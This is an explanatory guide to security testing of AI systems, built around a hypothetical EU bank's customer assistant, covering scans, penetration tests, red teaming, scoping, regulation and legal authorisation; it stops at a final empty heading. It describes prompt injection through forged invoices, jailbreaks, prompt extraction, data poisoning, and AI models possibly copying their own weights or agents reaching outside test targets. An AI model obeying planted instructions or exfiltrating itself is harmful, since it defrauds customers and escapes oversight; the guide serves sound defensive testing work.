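# Security testing of AI systems: scope, testers, access, confidentiality and qualifications

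## Vulnerability scans, penetration tests and red teaming: what each one is

Security testing means looking for weaknesses in a computer system before an attacker finds them. Three forms recur in standards, contracts and laws. A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known weaknesses. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope, which lists the components, actions and times the test covers. Red teaming means acting as an adversary with a goal, such as stealing a particular set of records, usually without warning the people who defend the system.

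Vulnerability scans, penetration tests and red teaming developed around ordinary software and networks. Companies now also apply them to AI systems, meaning a model together with the software, data, tools and infrastructure through which people use it. The methods only partly fit these systems, because a language model can seriously harm its owner without anyone compromising its servers, and much of what people call AI red teaming involves no break-in.

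### The example: a bank's customer assistant

A hypothetical but typical example is a retail bank in the European Union with a customer assistant in its app. When a customer types a question, the bank's software adds standing instructions and relevant passages from a document store, which holds the bank's terms and tariffs and letters that customers have uploaded. The software then sends all of this text through an interface to a language model that another company developed and runs. The model returns either an answer or a request to use the payment tool, which is software that can move money out of the customer's account. The bank rents its servers from a cloud host, and much of the code that connects the parts is open source.

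The bank runs the document store and the payment tool itself. The model, the cloud host's machines and the open-source packages are third-party components, which neither the bank nor any tester it hires owns. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from ETSI, defines a developer as an organisation that creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator as one that deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure or maintains it. Under these definitions, the model company is a developer and the bank is a system operator. The bank is probably a developer too, because writing the instructions and connecting the payment tool looks like adapting a system.

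### Vulnerability scans

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a vulnerability scanner works. The scanner identifies the machines on a network, their operating systems and applications, and their open ports. It then compares these details with a database of known vulnerabilities. The matches point to outdated versions, missing patches and wrong settings. A scanner given an administrator's password for each machine detects more than one that probes from outside.

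A vulnerability scan gives the buyer a list of findings, often with a risk level and advice on a fix for each. Scans are fast and cheap enough to repeat. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends scanning infrastructure at least once a month and applications whenever they change.

Someone who knows the system still has to review the list. Scanners report many weaknesses that do not exist, and their risk levels can mislead. In an example from Scarfone and colleagues, a scanner flags a file server for sending passwords unencrypted, although the organisation uses the server only for public files and no passwords. More fundamentally, scanners find weaknesses one at a time, so they will not show when several flaws, each rated low risk, can be combined to break in.

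In the bank's assistant, a scan would look for an open-source package with a published flaw, a document store that still has its default password, or weak encryption on the link to the model company. If the assistant would request a payment for anyone who asked persuasively, the scan would miss it, because no database of known software flaws has an entry for that. Some newer tools, such as Nvidia's garak, send a model a set of known attack prompts and score the replies. They work much like scans, and they also miss any attack that is not yet in the set.

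### Penetration tests

The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines penetration testing as a method of gaining assurance about a system by "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security" with an adversary's tools and techniques. Scarfone and colleagues define it in much the same way, and add that most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would.

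Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, before any testing starts, managers approve the test and set its goals, and the parties agree in writing on the rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do, to which targets, and when they must stop. In the discovery phase, the testers gather information and scan the targets. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they found. A successful exploit can give them more to discover, so they may return to the discovery phase. The final phase is reporting. The contract sets how long the test lasts, commonly days or a few weeks. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a test can damage a system or put it out of action, and that experienced testers reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

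A penetration test produces evidence about what an attacker could do. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) distinguishes a vulnerability report, which identifies a possible weakness, from a penetration test, which tries to establish whether an adversary could use that weakness to achieve something that matters. At the bank, testers with two ordinary customer accounts might try to read one customer's letters from the other's session, or to reach the payment tool without the customer's confirmation. Suppose an error message reveals the internal names of documents, and the document store does not check who is requesting them. A scanner might rate the first flaw as trivial and miss the second, but a tester who combined them could read other customers' letters.

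### Red teaming an organisation

NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines the term as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The group aims to improve the enterprise's security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and which defences work. A companion entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, describes the defenders, or blue team, as resisting the attack "over a significant period of time", in realistic operating conditions and under set rules. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, from a British body that examines security testers, adds that the mock attack is meant to evade detection.

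A penetration tester looks for as many ways in as the time allows, while a red team needs only one that works, and its client mainly wants to learn whether anyone noticed. The two kinds of test overlap, however. Scarfone and colleagues write that a penetration test can measure the defenders' ability to detect and respond to attacks, and they include deceiving a help desk by phone among its methods. A buyer can therefore learn more about a test from its rules of engagement than from its name.

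A red team at the bank might have the goal of moving money out of customers' accounts without the security staff raising an alarm. It could work for weeks or months, and it might never touch the assistant if calling the help desk got it further. Its report would give a timeline of what the team did, what the security staff saw, and when they acted.

### From war games to models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game of the Prussian army in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems,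 and in the 1990s commercial "tiger teams" did similar work for hire. After the attacks of September 2001, the US military and intelligence agencies also built units whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. Majumdar and colleagues consider this questioning of assumptions the core of red teaming, and think that much of the later work in AI has narrowed the method.

AI developers borrowed the term "red team" from computer security, and its meaning changed. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many people now understand an AI red team as a group that tries to make a generative model produce unwanted outputs. The testers may receive a list of things the model must not do, and they try one approach after another until it does them. They are trying to get past the model's safeguards, which are the filters, refusal training and monitoring that limit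 what a deployed model will do. The test need not involve entering a network or evading defenders.

At the bank, red teaming of the model would mean trying to get the assistant to give investment advice it has no licence to give, to insult a customer, or to explain how to disguise a fraudulent transfer. The testers produce a set of prompts and the bad replies to them. A red-teaming exercise has no standard length, and participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that the field had no best practices. People also use the term loosely for capability elicitation, which is finding out what a model can do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from a team at Microsoft, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking, in which testers score a model on a prepared set of questions.

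The two senses of "red teaming" overlap. Microsoft's team describes its work as probing both safety and security. If a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter makes the bank's assistant request a payment, that is both a harmful behaviour of the model and an attack on the bank. But the two kinds of test require different skills and are used to answer different questions, so a contract or law that asks for "red teaming" needs to state whether the target is the organisation or the model.

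The AI and cyber red-teaming communities have worked largely apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams from an earlier review. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported pre-engagement planning, scanning or analysis of ordinary software vulnerabilities. The difference is too consistent to be an accident of sampling, though published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial teams do, and Microsoft's team is one counterexample.

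### Why conventional tests do not transfer unchanged

The same input to a language model can give different outputs, because the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and the software around it usually draws from those probabilities at random. The assistant might refuse a forbidden request nine times and grant it on the tenth. Its response also depends on the earlier conversation and the documents it has been given. Ordinary software also has intermittent bugs, but testers treat them as the exception. A single refusal from a model proves little, and testers who report a successful attack need to say how many attempts they made. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want test reports to state how often an attack succeeded, or the conditions under which others can reproduce it.

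Results also go out of date quickly. The model company can replace the model behind the interface while the bank's own code stays the same. If that happens, last month's findings describe a system that is no longer in use. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot under specific conditions, which can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Scans and penetration tests cannot prove the absence of weaknesses either, and this limit is more serious when customers can type anything into the system.

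Conventional software and AI models also have different kinds of weakness. When a scan finds an unpatched library, someone installs the patch. Sinha and colleagues observe that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control, and that a small code change often fixes them. A model's tendency to follow instructions buried in a document comes from its training and is not contained in any line of code. More training and better filters may make the behaviour rarer, but the bank still cannot report it as fixed. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, and researchers have studied them for over a decade with little progress towards a fix.

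Sinha and colleagues point out that systems other than AI also have weaknesses that cannot be fully fixed. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, so engineers block known exploits and add layers of defence. The researchers suggest recording a weakness that cannot be fixed as a class, with each concrete attack as a separate instance. For the bank, the sensible response to such a finding is probably a safeguard outside the model, such as a payment tool that releases money only after the customer confirms on a separate screen. Under ETSI's standard, a developer that cannot resolve a threat has to tell system operators, who have to tell their users.

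The definition of success is the hardest part of penetration testing to carry over to AI systems. A penetration tester normally shows that they got in by displaying stolen data or control of a machine. But an attacker could plant an instruction in a document that makes the bank's assistant give customers the wrong account number for their mortgage payments. A conventional test could pass the system because nobody has stolen a password or altered a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose counting such a case as penetration whenever an adversary can feasibly induce behaviour that defeats one of the system's operational objectives. Their definition requires a stated threat model, a feasible path for the adversary, observable behaviour and an objective that the behaviour violates. An assistant that misquotes a fee with no adversary involved has a defect, but this does not count as penetration.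 The proposal seems right for the bank, though it rests on an invented example of a security assistant rather than trials with working testers. It also requires the bank to write down its objectives before the test begins.

Some researchers conclude that AI needs its own testing institutions, with separate channels for disclosing flaws and separate rewards for people who report them. Sinha and colleagues disagree because attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. They are surely right about an attack on the payment tool, which passes through both the model and the software. Their argument is weaker when a distressed customer gets a harmful reply, because there is no attacker for testers to imitate.

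### Three documents and whom they bind

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, grew out of a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting standards. It is meant for developers, system operators and those who control data, but it binds an organisation only if a contract or law requires compliance or the organisation itself claims to conform.

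*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. The duties behind the chapter are legally binding whether or not a provider signs, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can issue fines from August 2026. These duties affect the bank only through the company that supplies its model.

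The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation that has applied directly in every member state since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial entities to test their information systems, and it puts technology suppliers that EU supervisors designate as critical under direct oversight. Of the three documents, DORA is the only one that the bank in the example is legally required to follow.

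## Which parts of an AI system a test should cover

A test gives evidence only about the components the testers attacked. If the bank hires a firm to "test the assistant" and the firm spends two weeks typing questions into the app, the bank will learn a good deal about the model and its filters but almost nothing about who can read the document store. So the scope has to name the components to test, and whoever writes it needs to know how each one can fail.

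### The layers, from the model to the staff

A language model can give forbidden advice, repeat personal data memorised in training, or obey an instruction an attacker has hidden in its input. Red teaming in the model sense suits the search for these weaknesses, usually after an automated run of known attack prompts. Buyers easily overlook model functions that the application does not use. The bank's assistant handles text, but if the model behind it also reads images, an attacker may try to send it one. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from these unused functions, and Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, advises companies to consider them when they list threats. Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, wrote the guide for the UK government to accompany the voluntary code behind ETSI's standard. He also wants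 companies to scan any model file they download, since some file formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the model.

The next layer is the system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions, and the filters around the model. Customers may get the model to ignore or reveal its instructions, or get a forbidden request past a filter by rewording it or encoding it in an unusual way. Model red teaming also suits this layer, provided that the testers attack the assistant in the form customers use. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from an open project on AI security, recommends sending attacks through the system's own interface, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. It also calls for testing with harmless requests. Without them, a filter that blocked every question about transfers would do very well in the test, even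 though it would make the assistant useless.

Retrieved data brings two dangers. The search software may give the model a passage that the customer has no right to see, and a passage may contain an attacker's instructions. A penetration test suits both, because testers have to follow data through the system. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking access by querying the search index directly with different users' credentials. An index that returns another customer's letter fails the test even if the model does not quote it, because the index has already released data it should have withheld. To test planted instructions, testers upload a document containing them by the ordinary route, confirm that a realistic question retrieves it, and only then check whether the model follows them. If testers skip the retrieval check and nothing happens, they cannot tell whether the model ignored the instructions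 or the search never found the document.

When a model can use tools, a bad reply can lead to a harmful action. The usual fault is a permission broader than the job needs, such as a payment tool that can pay anyone when customers only want to pay people they have paid before. ETSI requires developers and system operators to grant only the permissions that the system needs to function. Sotiropoulos suggests giving a security specialist the full list of connected systems and permissions and asking what harm could result, including from the model calling the systems in the wrong order. Penetration testers can then bypass the model and send forged payment requests directly to the tool. The OWASP AI Exchange does not regard a ban on paying strangers as enforced if it exists only as a sentence in the system prompt.

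Orchestration software assembles the prompt, tracks the conversation and passes on tool requests. It can have all the ordinary flaws of web software. For example, if it fails to clean the model's reply before the app displays it, code in the reply may run on the customer's phone. It can also mishandle situations specific to AI systems, such as a conversation that outgrows what the model can read at once, or a tool that returns an error halfway through a task (the software might then repeat a payment that already went through). Where several AI agents work together, one compromised agent may forge messages to the others. A vulnerability scan will find outdated packages in this layer, but finding the other flaws requires a penetration test.

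The hosting layer includes the servers, storage, gateways and secret keys, and can be tested with both scans and penetration tests. The document store needs particular attention because it holds each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Someone who steals a backup may be able to reconstruct the text from the embeddings without querying the assistant.

Attackers who reach the training pipeline can poison the data or tamper with the model. Testing the finished model is a weak check on this, and ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its standard therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from, so they can check whether a reported poisoning affected them. A better test is a penetration test of the systems that hold the data, or a red team that tries to change the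 data unnoticed. The bank has no training pipeline unless it fine-tunes the model on its own examples.

The last layer is monitoring and staff. An attack may leave no record or raise an alert that nobody reads, and an employee who has already handled many requests that day may approve a harmful one without looking at it. A penetration test can establish whether an AI agent can suppress or alter its own logs. Of the three activities, only red teaming of the organisation properly tests the staff, because people who know about a test watch more closely than usual. The OWASP AI Exchange includes the people who approve requests among the targets, and recommends testing whether false urgency, confusion or repetition wears them down.

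### Deriving a scope from a threat model

No bank will pay for a deep test of all these layers, so each bank has to choose which ones to test deeply. Sotiropoulos recommends basing the scope of testing on the threats identified in a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack a system, how and why. The bank can follow the order of the OWASP AI Exchange's general procedure, which moves from objectives to the system and the threats to it, and then to attack scenarios that testers can carry out.

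The organisation first lists the outcomes it cannot accept: money leaving an account without the customer's consent, a customer reading another customer's documents, and the assistant giving out false payment details.

Then it draws a diagram of the system, marking the owner of every component and every flow of data, and looks for the points where text enters from outside. Customers' questions and uploaded letters are the obvious ones. The bank's own terms and tariffs are another, since employees edit them. The payment tool's results may be a fourth if they include payment references, because a stranger can write anything in the reference field of a transfer.

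The third step is to list possible attackers and the access or abilities each starts with. For the bank, these might be a customer with an ordinary account, a fraudster who can persuade a customer to upload a forged invoice, an employee who can edit the tariff pages, and a criminal who has tampered with an open-source package. The bank then rates each threat by likelihood and severity. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attack methods, and not to dismiss a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

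Next the bank traces a path from each attacker to each unacceptable outcome and turns every stage of it into a test. The fraudster's path runs from the forged invoice through the document store and the model to the payment tool, and gives four tests:

1. Does a realistic question from the customer bring up the invoice?
2. If so, in what share of attempts does the model request the payment that the hidden text asks for?
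3. Does the payment tool refuse a request that the customer has not confirmed, when testers send one to it directly?
4. Does anyone at the bank notice?

If the assistant fails the second test but passes the third, the bank has a weakness to monitor. Failing both would be a reason to delay the launch.

The curious customer's path is shorter. Testers would test the search index with two customers' credentials and check how the app handles sessions. For the dishonest employee, they would edit a tariff page in a copy of the system and see whether the assistant passes on a false account number. For the tampered package, they would run a scan and check how the bank verifies the software it installs.

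The resulting scope consists of model red teaming through the app's interface, scans of the servers and packages, and a penetration test of the document store, orchestration software and payment tool. The fourth test belongs to a separate, unannounced exercise. The scope excludes theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, because the bank does not hold them. It also excludes the model company's training pipeline and the cloud host's buildings. ETSI recommends that the bank obtain assurance about these excluded parts from the companies responsible. The bank needs the owner's consent to test any third-party component that stays in scope. The OWASP AI Exchange says testers should agree minimum coverage in advance and report anything they did not test as a finding. This rule is worth putting in the contract, because readers of the final report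 will otherwise assume that testers found no problems in any component it does not mention.

A scope made this way covers only the problems the bank can imagine, so it makes sense to reserve part of the testing time, perhaps a fifth, for testers to pursue whatever looks odd to them.

### Four worked cases from the UK guide

Sotiropoulos applies the UK code to four invented organisations. The first offers a chatbot built on another company's model, much as the bank does. The second is a mid-size software company that takes an openly available classification model, trains it further on transaction data and hosts the result as a fraud detector. The third develops a large model that handles text, audio and images and sells access to it. The fourth is a small organisation that builds a language model for a specialised use, such as legal work, and may release it for anyone to download.

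| Case | What the testers examine | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Common weaknesses of language-model applications, above all instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs; the application, its interface and the platform | External accredited penetration testers, with automated tests of each build |
| Fraud detection | Evasion, meaning fraudulent transactions altered to look normal; the application, interfaces and platform | External accredited penetration testers, with AI attacks added to their scope |
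| LLM platform | Jailbreaks, bias, memorised training data, and extraction, meaning copying the model through its answers; the platform and interface | Multi-disciplinary red teams, including reputable outside testers, and penetration testers for the platform |
| Open-access model | The same model weaknesses as for the LLM platform | A light internal red team and volunteers from the open-source community, with paid experts if money allows |

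The scope of a test depends on what the organisation controls. The chatbot's owner can read the model company's published evaluations instead of running its own, and Sotiropoulos sees no need for it to monitor the model's internal states, since another party runs the model. The fraud-detection company trained its own model, so its threat model has to cover the development environment as well as the live service. Its report to customers should be specific. In his example, the company tells them that the detector catches fewer disguised frauds when the payment goes to a shop the customer already uses.

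The fourth case is the least convincing. The small organisation faces the same model weaknesses as the large developer but relies mainly on volunteers to find them. Once people have downloaded the weights, it cannot recall them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards, so the organisation with the least money of the four arguably needs the most testing before release. The guide offers the cases as illustrations, without results from real tests, and none closely matches an assistant that can move money. The nearest is a chatbot connected to a booking system, and a bank that copied that row would have to add the payment tool.

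ETSI requires developers to test models, applications and systems before releasing them, and system operators to test before deployment, with the developers' support. It recommends independent testers but does not require them.

### The model alone or the whole system

During the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, there was disagreement over how far a developer should answer for systems that other companies build around its model. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), a two-page response to the second draft, asked for the code to cover only "practices that can be implemented exclusively at the model layer". The paper names no author, but an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), records that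 Microsoft Deutschland GmbH submitted it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

Microsoft objected to a provision that, by its account, would have required developers to evaluate a model for every existing and future deployment relevant to a risk, which no developer could do. It also argued that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems already address system-level risks, and that monitoring customers' systems after release would raise privacy problems. Microsoft accepted that model-level and system-level assessments have to work together, but disagreed about who should be responsible for each.

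The first lesson in the Microsoft red team's 2025 paper on 100 generative AI products is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The second is that an attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients, which are calculations on a model's internals that researchers use to construct attacks. Simpler attacks on the surrounding system often work. One of the paper's case studies concerns an outdated video-processing component, a flaw that no test of a model would reveal. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and misses behaviour that emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose red teaming at two levels, one for the model and one for the whole system throughout its development.

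Suppose a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document once in 200 attempts. When it is tested alone, this produces only an occasional odd sentence, and its developer might reasonably call that a pass. A bank then connects the model to a payment tool that doesn't require confirmation. If fraudsters get 10,000 forged invoices with hidden instructions into the bank's document store and customers ask about each one once, the same model will request about 50 fraudulent payments.

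Under Microsoft's division of labour, the developer has done its part and the bank has to find the problem. That works if the developer publishes the rate and someone requires the bank to test. DORA does require the bank to test. The AI Act's high-risk category covers uses such as credit scoring, but probably not an assistant that answers questions and makes payments. A furniture shop with a similar assistant might have no legal duty to test the combination, so Microsoft is too optimistic in claiming that other rules already cover the system level.

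Testing only the bank's system leaves the opposite gap. If the bank adds a confirmation screen and its assistant passes, the bank has no particular reason to tell anyone about the model's weakness. A hundred other companies that use the same model without such a screen remain exposed, and only the developer can reduce the rate for all of them. The two-level proposal of Majumdar and colleagues therefore seems right, although it leaves open who pays for the system-level test.

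The final code is narrower than the provision Microsoft described, but it still covers more than the model alone. Signatories have to evaluate a model with the tools and surrounding software they expect it to be used with. They base this expectation on the integrations they plan or consider for the model, and on known integrations of similar models if they cannot rule out a similar use. This is a workable compromise, since a developer can test with a typical payment tool without knowing the bank's. However, the requirement applies only to systemic risks, such as large-scale cyber-attacks or help with biological weapons. A forged invoice falls far below that threshold, so the bank still has to run its own test.

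### What the EU code asks developers to protect and test

The bank left theft of the weights out of its scope because it assumed that the model company deals with it. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so under a security appendix to the EU code, model companies that have signed the code should install, and have tested, the networks, physical access controls and software that protect the weights.

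A signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences must withstand. These include insiders and at least one defined outside threat, a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has its own attack infrastructure but no access to the company at the start. A red team hired to steal the weights could use this threat model as its brief.

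The network measures include multi-factor authentication and separate guest networks. Signatories admit only necessary staff to data centres and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices. The software measures are the most specific to AI. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and check at least every six months which people and programs have access to them. A security team or automated tools review any interface with access to the weights for vulnerabilities and leaks. The appendix also covers insiders, and the code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models, which might copy their own weights out.

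A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It is exempt if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model, because a thief would gain little. The code's other evaluations include attempts to defeat a model's safeguards by jailbreaking or further training. A company could pass those while leaving its weights on a badly protected server, so the bank should ask its supplier about both the safeguards and the security of the weights.

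### When a change makes an old test void

A scope describes a system on a particular date. ETSI's provision 5.4.1-2 recommends, but does not require, that developers retest a system after a major update. It does not define "major", mention new tools or data sources, or declare earlier test results void.

Two binding provisions in the same standard require developers and system operators to repeat their threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life, and to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Connecting a new tool is surely a configuration change, and it creates paths through the threat model that no earlier test has covered.

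Sotiropoulos recommends a full security assessment for every major update, including penetration testing and model red teaming. His examples involve less testing. When the chatbot's owner moves to a new major version of the underlying model, it runs automated tests to check that its safeguards still work. That may be enough for a chatbot that only produces text. But if a new model is much better at calling tools, the old test prompts may not provoke unsafe behaviour, and the bank would want human testers to try to provoke it.

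Repeating everything after each change would be wasteful. The bank can instead ask which paths in its threat model run through the part that changed:

- A new model version voids every result that depended on the model's behaviour, including the rate at which it obeys hidden instructions. The direct tests of the payment tool still stand, because the model took no part in them.
- A new tool needs its own permission tests. It also reopens the tests for hidden instructions, since an instruction that could once produce only a false answer might now cancel a card.
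- A new data source, such as customers' emails, calls for tests of access and of planted text.
- A reworded system prompt can usually make do with the automated set of attacks.

This helps only if the bank knows that something has changed. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on one version of the model while it tests the next. The bank should ask for both in its contract with the model company. Its test report should also record the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and data sources the testers used, so that a later reader can tell whether the report still describes the system in use.

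## Permission to test components that belong to others

The bank can let testers attack its own payment tool, but it can't give them permission to attack other systems the assistant depends on, such as the model company's servers, the cloud host's machines or the website that distributes the open-source packages it uses.

### Why the same act can be a test or a crime

Suppose a tester logs in to a bank's system as one customer and finds a way to read another customer's letters. If the bank agreed to this in writing, the tester has done the job well, but without anyone's agreement the tester has probably committed a crime, even if they use the letters only to report the flaw.

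The difference is authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to control access to the computer or data. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. A 2013 EU directive, which matters more to this bank, requires member states to criminalise intentional break-ins that neither the owner nor another right holder has allowed, at least when they are not minor. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies can sue under the CFAA and that many violations are also crimes.

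Testing in good faith gives testers only limited legal protection. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research. That policy guides federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

The bank's consent covers only what the bank controls. Its contract with the model company lets it send text and receive replies, but gives it no say over who may enter the servers that produce them. The bank therefore cannot give a testing firm permission to enter those servers, however the two word their agreement. A tester who broke in might argue that they honestly believed the bank could consent, but this would be a poor defence to rely on.

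Hostile prompts are harder to classify, because a tester who sends one through the bank's account is using access that the model company has granted. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use the CFAA against people who access a model in unintended ways, though they acknowledge that the legal analysis of attacks on models is complicated. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a jailbreak sent through a paid account looks more like a breach of contract than a crime, unless it exposes data the account was never meant to reach. A breach could still hurt the bank badly, because the model company might close the account that runs its live assistant.

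### What the rules of engagement must settle

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, so its rules have to work for testers the company has never met. The Anthropic bounty policy of 7 May 2026 is a useful starting point for the rules of a private test, although a private contract needs to say more about when to stop and who pays for damage. The bank and its testers have seven points to agree on:

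- Targets. The rules list each address, application and model version that testers may attack, with the dates and hours, and name what is off limits. An address does not prove who owns a system. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a third party owns or runs, even where they sit under an Anthropic domain.
- Forbidden actions. Anthropic forbids testers to flood its systems with traffic, deceive its staff or exploit a flaw further than they need to in order to prove it exists. The bank would add that no test may send money to a real payee or plant instructions in a document that a real customer's question might retrieve.
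- Accounts. Anthropic's bounty hunters must register with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and put their username in every request. This lets defenders tell them from criminals. The bank should create invented customers for the test, and should ask the model company for a separate account, so that a suspension does not take the live assistant down.
- Data. Testers work with made-up letters where they can. If they come across a real one, the researcher rules that Longpre and colleagues suggest would have them stop, report it at once and delete every copy.
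- Stop conditions. Testers halt if a real customer's record appears, if the app slows down for the public, or if any request goes to an address outside the target list. The last condition needs an automatic block when the testers use AI agents, since several agents reached outside organisations during tests in 2026.
- Contacts. Each side names a person who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to stop the test. In an unannounced red-team exercise, at least one person at the bank has to know about it, or the security staff may call the police.
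- Liability. The contract states who pays if the test interrupts payments and who answers a claim from a supplier. An indemnity can move the cost of a lawsuit from the testers to the bank, but it cannot turn unauthorised access into authorised access.

A careful testing firm will also ask the bank to show that it owns each target or has the owner's written consent, and attach the proof to the rules of engagement. Discovering that a server belongs to someone else causes the least trouble at this stage.

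### The bank's assistant, owner by owner

The bank owns the orchestration software, the payment tool and the contents of its document store, apart from the customers' letters. It can authorise attacks on all of this software. But the payment tool sends instructions to a payment network that other banks share, so testers should work on a copy connected to a simulated network. The bank's consent to a security test does not settle whether a contractor may read the customers' letters, which contain personal data, so testers can use invented letters instead.

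The cloud host owns the physical machines and the software that keeps customers' data separate. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud host, stopped requiring advance approval for tests of several common services in 2019. Customers may attack what they rent if the service is on Amazon's permitted list, but they may not attack Amazon's underlying infrastructure. They need separate arrangements for tests that flood a service with traffic. So a tester may try to get into the bank's document store, but may not try to escape from the bank's rented machine into another customer's. Hosts revise these terms, so the rules of engagement should record the version in force when the test begins. If the bank buys its model through the cloud host, it also has to check the model company's terms.

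Open-source packages are the easiest case because their licences let anyone copy the code, so testers can examine and test a package on their own machines without asking its maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), which applies to flaws that the company finds with its own models, likewise covers open-source software generally but closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission to do the research. Testers still need permission to test the project's website, its maintainers' accounts or the public registry that distributes the package. Publishing a tampered package on that registry to test the bank's update process could infect strangers' machines, but the bank can run the same test with a private registry.

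The terms of permission are least settled for components that belong to the model's developer. Developers have separate rules for breaking into their systems and for making a model misbehave.

Anthropic limits its main bounty to infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers are out of scope, though the company gives an email address for reporting them. Its disclosure policy also excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models, but the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks under it. People can therefore report a jailbreak under this policy, but it includes no promise about the testing that led to the report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a separate programme in which the company invites outsiders to test for jailbreaks.

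OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its help pages refer testers to a disclosure policy, which OpenAI says explains how to request authorisation and which types of test are in scope. OpenAI's policy for cataloguing security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses. On 25 March 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the bounty's scenarios include instructions planted by third parties and data theft through AI agents. These are close to the bank's forged invoice, but the bounty is for flaws in OpenAI's products, and the assistant is the bank's product.

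None of these programmes quite covers a firm that the bank has hired to test the bank's own assistant. Ordinary use of the interface surely includes some testing, since nobody could build on it responsibly otherwise, but an automated monitor may flag several thousand hostile prompts in a week. It is sensible to tell the model company beforehand what the testers will send, from which account and when, and to get its agreement in writing.

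Testers who use a model as a tool need a further permission. Anthropic's usage policy allows security testing on systems that users own or whose owner has authorised the work, but the company's safeguards may still block a request to write attack code. Testers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic says has a "Red Team Access" tier for authorised penetration testing and red teaming. Approval covers only the use of Claude and does not give testers the right to attack anyone's system.

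### What remains if the owner refuses

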